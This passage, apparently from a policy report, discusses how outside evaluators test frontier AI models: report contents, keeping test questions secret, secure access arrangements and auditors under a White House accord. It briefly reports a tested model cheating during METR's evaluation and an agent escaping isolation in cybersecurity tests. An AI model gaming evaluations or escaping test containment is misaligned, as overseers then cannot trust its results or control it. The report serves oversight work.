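OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one test of its models in Codex, its own coding software. This is reasonable for measuring what customers can do, though the results then reflect Codex as well as the model. An evaluator who suspects that Codex makes a weakness in the model harder to see would also need to test the model in another harness.

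OpenAI's playbook does not cover how to test a model's tendency to misbehave, and its disclosure list leaves out who paid, who chose the evaluator and who could block the report. An evaluator could follow all of its technical advice and still be unable to publish. AEF-1 addresses these points, so the two work best together.

### What a shareable report should contain

Government institutes have been working on what reports should contain. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who use tests that a computer can score. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Canada, Britain, Japan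 and the United States.

An invented example shows what they are asking for. A report that says only "the model scored 83% on a biology test" is almost useless. Compare it with this:

"From May 4 to May 22 we tested whether the developer's second release candidate could correct mistakes in laboratory plans, with its safety filters off and no internet access. It answered 83 of our 100 private questions correctly (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%). Another model marked the answers. Two biologists checked 30 of them and disagreed with two marks. We rewrote the instructions twice because the tested model misunderstood them, which raised its score from 71%. The developer paid our costs and removed one sentence about training, which did not affect our conclusions."

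The evaluation's purpose comes first because it determines what the score can show. Answering questions about laboratory plans is different from doing laboratory work, and a reader worried about weapons needs to know the difference. The International Network says evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, because that choice limits what they can claim afterwards.

The model's version and settings let readers judge whether the result applies to the product they use. The dates and access conditions show whether the evaluator had time to look further. The rewritten instructions matter because a model's score depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked to raise it. The network asks evaluators to record each change they made, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

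The confidence interval estimates how the score might vary with a different set of similar questions. A rival model that scored 87 would therefore not be clearly better, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute points out. But the interval does not cover mistakes in marking. Two disagreements in 30 suggest that the automated marker is wrong about 7% of the time, though the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 21%. If the marker is mostly too generous, the score of 83 is too high, and more questions would not correct it.

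The last sentence of the example covers payment and omissions. Readers might also want to know how the company chose the evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for evaluation reports in which auditors disclose this, along with their expertise and the resources available. Only the company could disclose whether it had commissioned other evaluations and left them unpublished.

The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out tests of agents and of how models tend to behave. Most of METR's and Apollo's work consists of such tests, so the most detailed official advice applies mainly to simpler tests.

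### Keeping test questions secret

The Canadian institute would withhold dangerous questions, their answers and descriptions of how evaluators got past safeguards, because these could help someone cause harm. It would also withhold many harmless questions, because developers may train later models on published ones, on purpose or by accident. A high score would then show only that the model has seen the answers.

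Evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked dangerous questions, and provide harmless examples, instead of publishing the questions themselves. The institute also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would learn enough to understand the result, governments or other trusted bodies could see more under controls, and developers would get the details they need to fix a vulnerability.

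Giving the developer details of a test can spoil it, however. SecureBio shares one set of tasks with nobody. For other private tasks, it gives companies only overall scores and withholds the solutions, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. It also hides a distinctive string of text, called a canary, in its tests. If a model can reproduce the string, the test has probably leaked.

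Comparing the two sets of tasks can reveal a leak even without a canary. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 shared tasks but only 60 of 100 equally difficult secret ones. The gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the shared tasks may have reached the training data. With only 20 tasks in each set, the same percentages would give a standard error of about 14 points, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

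This secrecy makes SecureBio's own work harder to check. To compare two models properly, another researcher would want to know which tasks each one solved, and overall scores do not show this. Publishing the result for each numbered task without its text would help, but a developer might use its logs to work out which tasks its model failed. A safer option is to let another trusted evaluator or a government institute keep a copy of the questions and rerun the test. The Canadian institute thinks the network's members are well suited to holding such tests.

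### Ways to give access without losing secrets

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to theft. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they list seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental leaks and tampering, and rate how serious each is for six types of access. A developer can then match its precautions to the type of access it gives.

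One of their seven risks is access that persists after it should have ended. They recommend setting time limits on access and giving evaluators only what they need. This is good security practice, but it makes tests harder to repeat, which is why Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep stable access to older models. A developer could satisfy both by keeping the model, closing an evaluator's account when the work ends, and promising to reopen it for a named purpose, such as checking a disputed result.

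A secure room on the company's premises protects the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the "clean rooms" in which companies considering a merger examine each other's records. But the evaluator cannot choose when or where she works, and she may not be able to use her own software. If she also has to leave her notes behind, she cannot check a detail that a reader questions months later. METR had this problem after its work at OpenAI. An evaluator should at least be able to reserve a return visit and have the company preserve her files.

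Company laptops let evaluators see internal documents without copying them to their own machines. But the company may be able to monitor everything on those laptops. If it can see which documents an evaluator opens, it may guess what she suspects before she has finished. The agreement could allow only a security team that is not involved in the evaluation to review the monitoring logs, and only when there are signs of a leak.

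A company can also show its most sensitive material to only one or two members of the evaluator's team under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust those members, who may have nobody to ask if they disagree about what a document means. A lead auditor who has not seen the document would have to sign a conclusion that partly depends on it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share outside the company. This would give evaluators more information than a refusal, but the summaries could contain errors, as the work of METR's AI readers did at OpenAI. METR could check some of those errors against the transcripts. An evaluator who receives only summaries cannot do this unless the company lets her compare some of them with the originals.

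The most ambitious method would protect both the developer and the evaluator by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions. Neither can see the other's material, and only the results they agreed on come out. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined's PySyft software has been tried this way with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

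An enclave works well for a fixed set of questions but much less well for exploration, because the evaluator has to decide in advance what the program may reveal. If METR had received only GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, it could not have found the cheating that made its estimate so uncertain. Releasing full transcripts would solve this but would also reveal more about the model. The evaluator must also check that the developer loaded the right model, because the enclave would protect a different model in the same way.

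Simpler precautions can also protect evaluators' questions. OpenAI, for example, says it offers not to retain evaluators' data "where needed". Evaluators cannot easily verify that a company has deleted their data, so they should still withhold some questions.

Outside tests can create risks as well. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations run by outside partners, OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards, how partners isolate their tests, and when they must report an incident. Stricter isolation would make another escape less likely, but it would also take more of evaluators' time and make the tests less realistic, since an agent without internet access cannot do everything a real attacker could.

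### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six American companies will soon have to put such arrangements into practice. In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

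Both deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed on September 29. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord is not limited to future systems.

The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. Until January they can check whether a company follows its own safety policy and whether its public statements are true, but not whether its controls meet the common minimum. One advantage of this order is that auditors who have seen the companies' controls could point out gaps in the draft standards.

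An auditor's independence will also be hard to protect with so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for these six companies and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its fees from each one, so it would need other clients or a higher limit.

Neither deadline determines who will see the auditors' findings. A company could keep them for its board, send them to the government or publish a summary. Some existing rules might still lead to partial disclosure. California's SB 53 requires only a summary of how far outsiders were involved. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the European code, so they must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators of their models, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

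In an American lawsuit against an AI company, the reasoning that led a court to order Capital One to hand over its report would favour the plaintiff, because the AI company had publicly promised to hire an auditor. Everyone else's access will depend on the company's contracts with its auditors. If those contracts have terms like OpenAI's from 2025, the public might not even learn what the auditor was forbidden to say.
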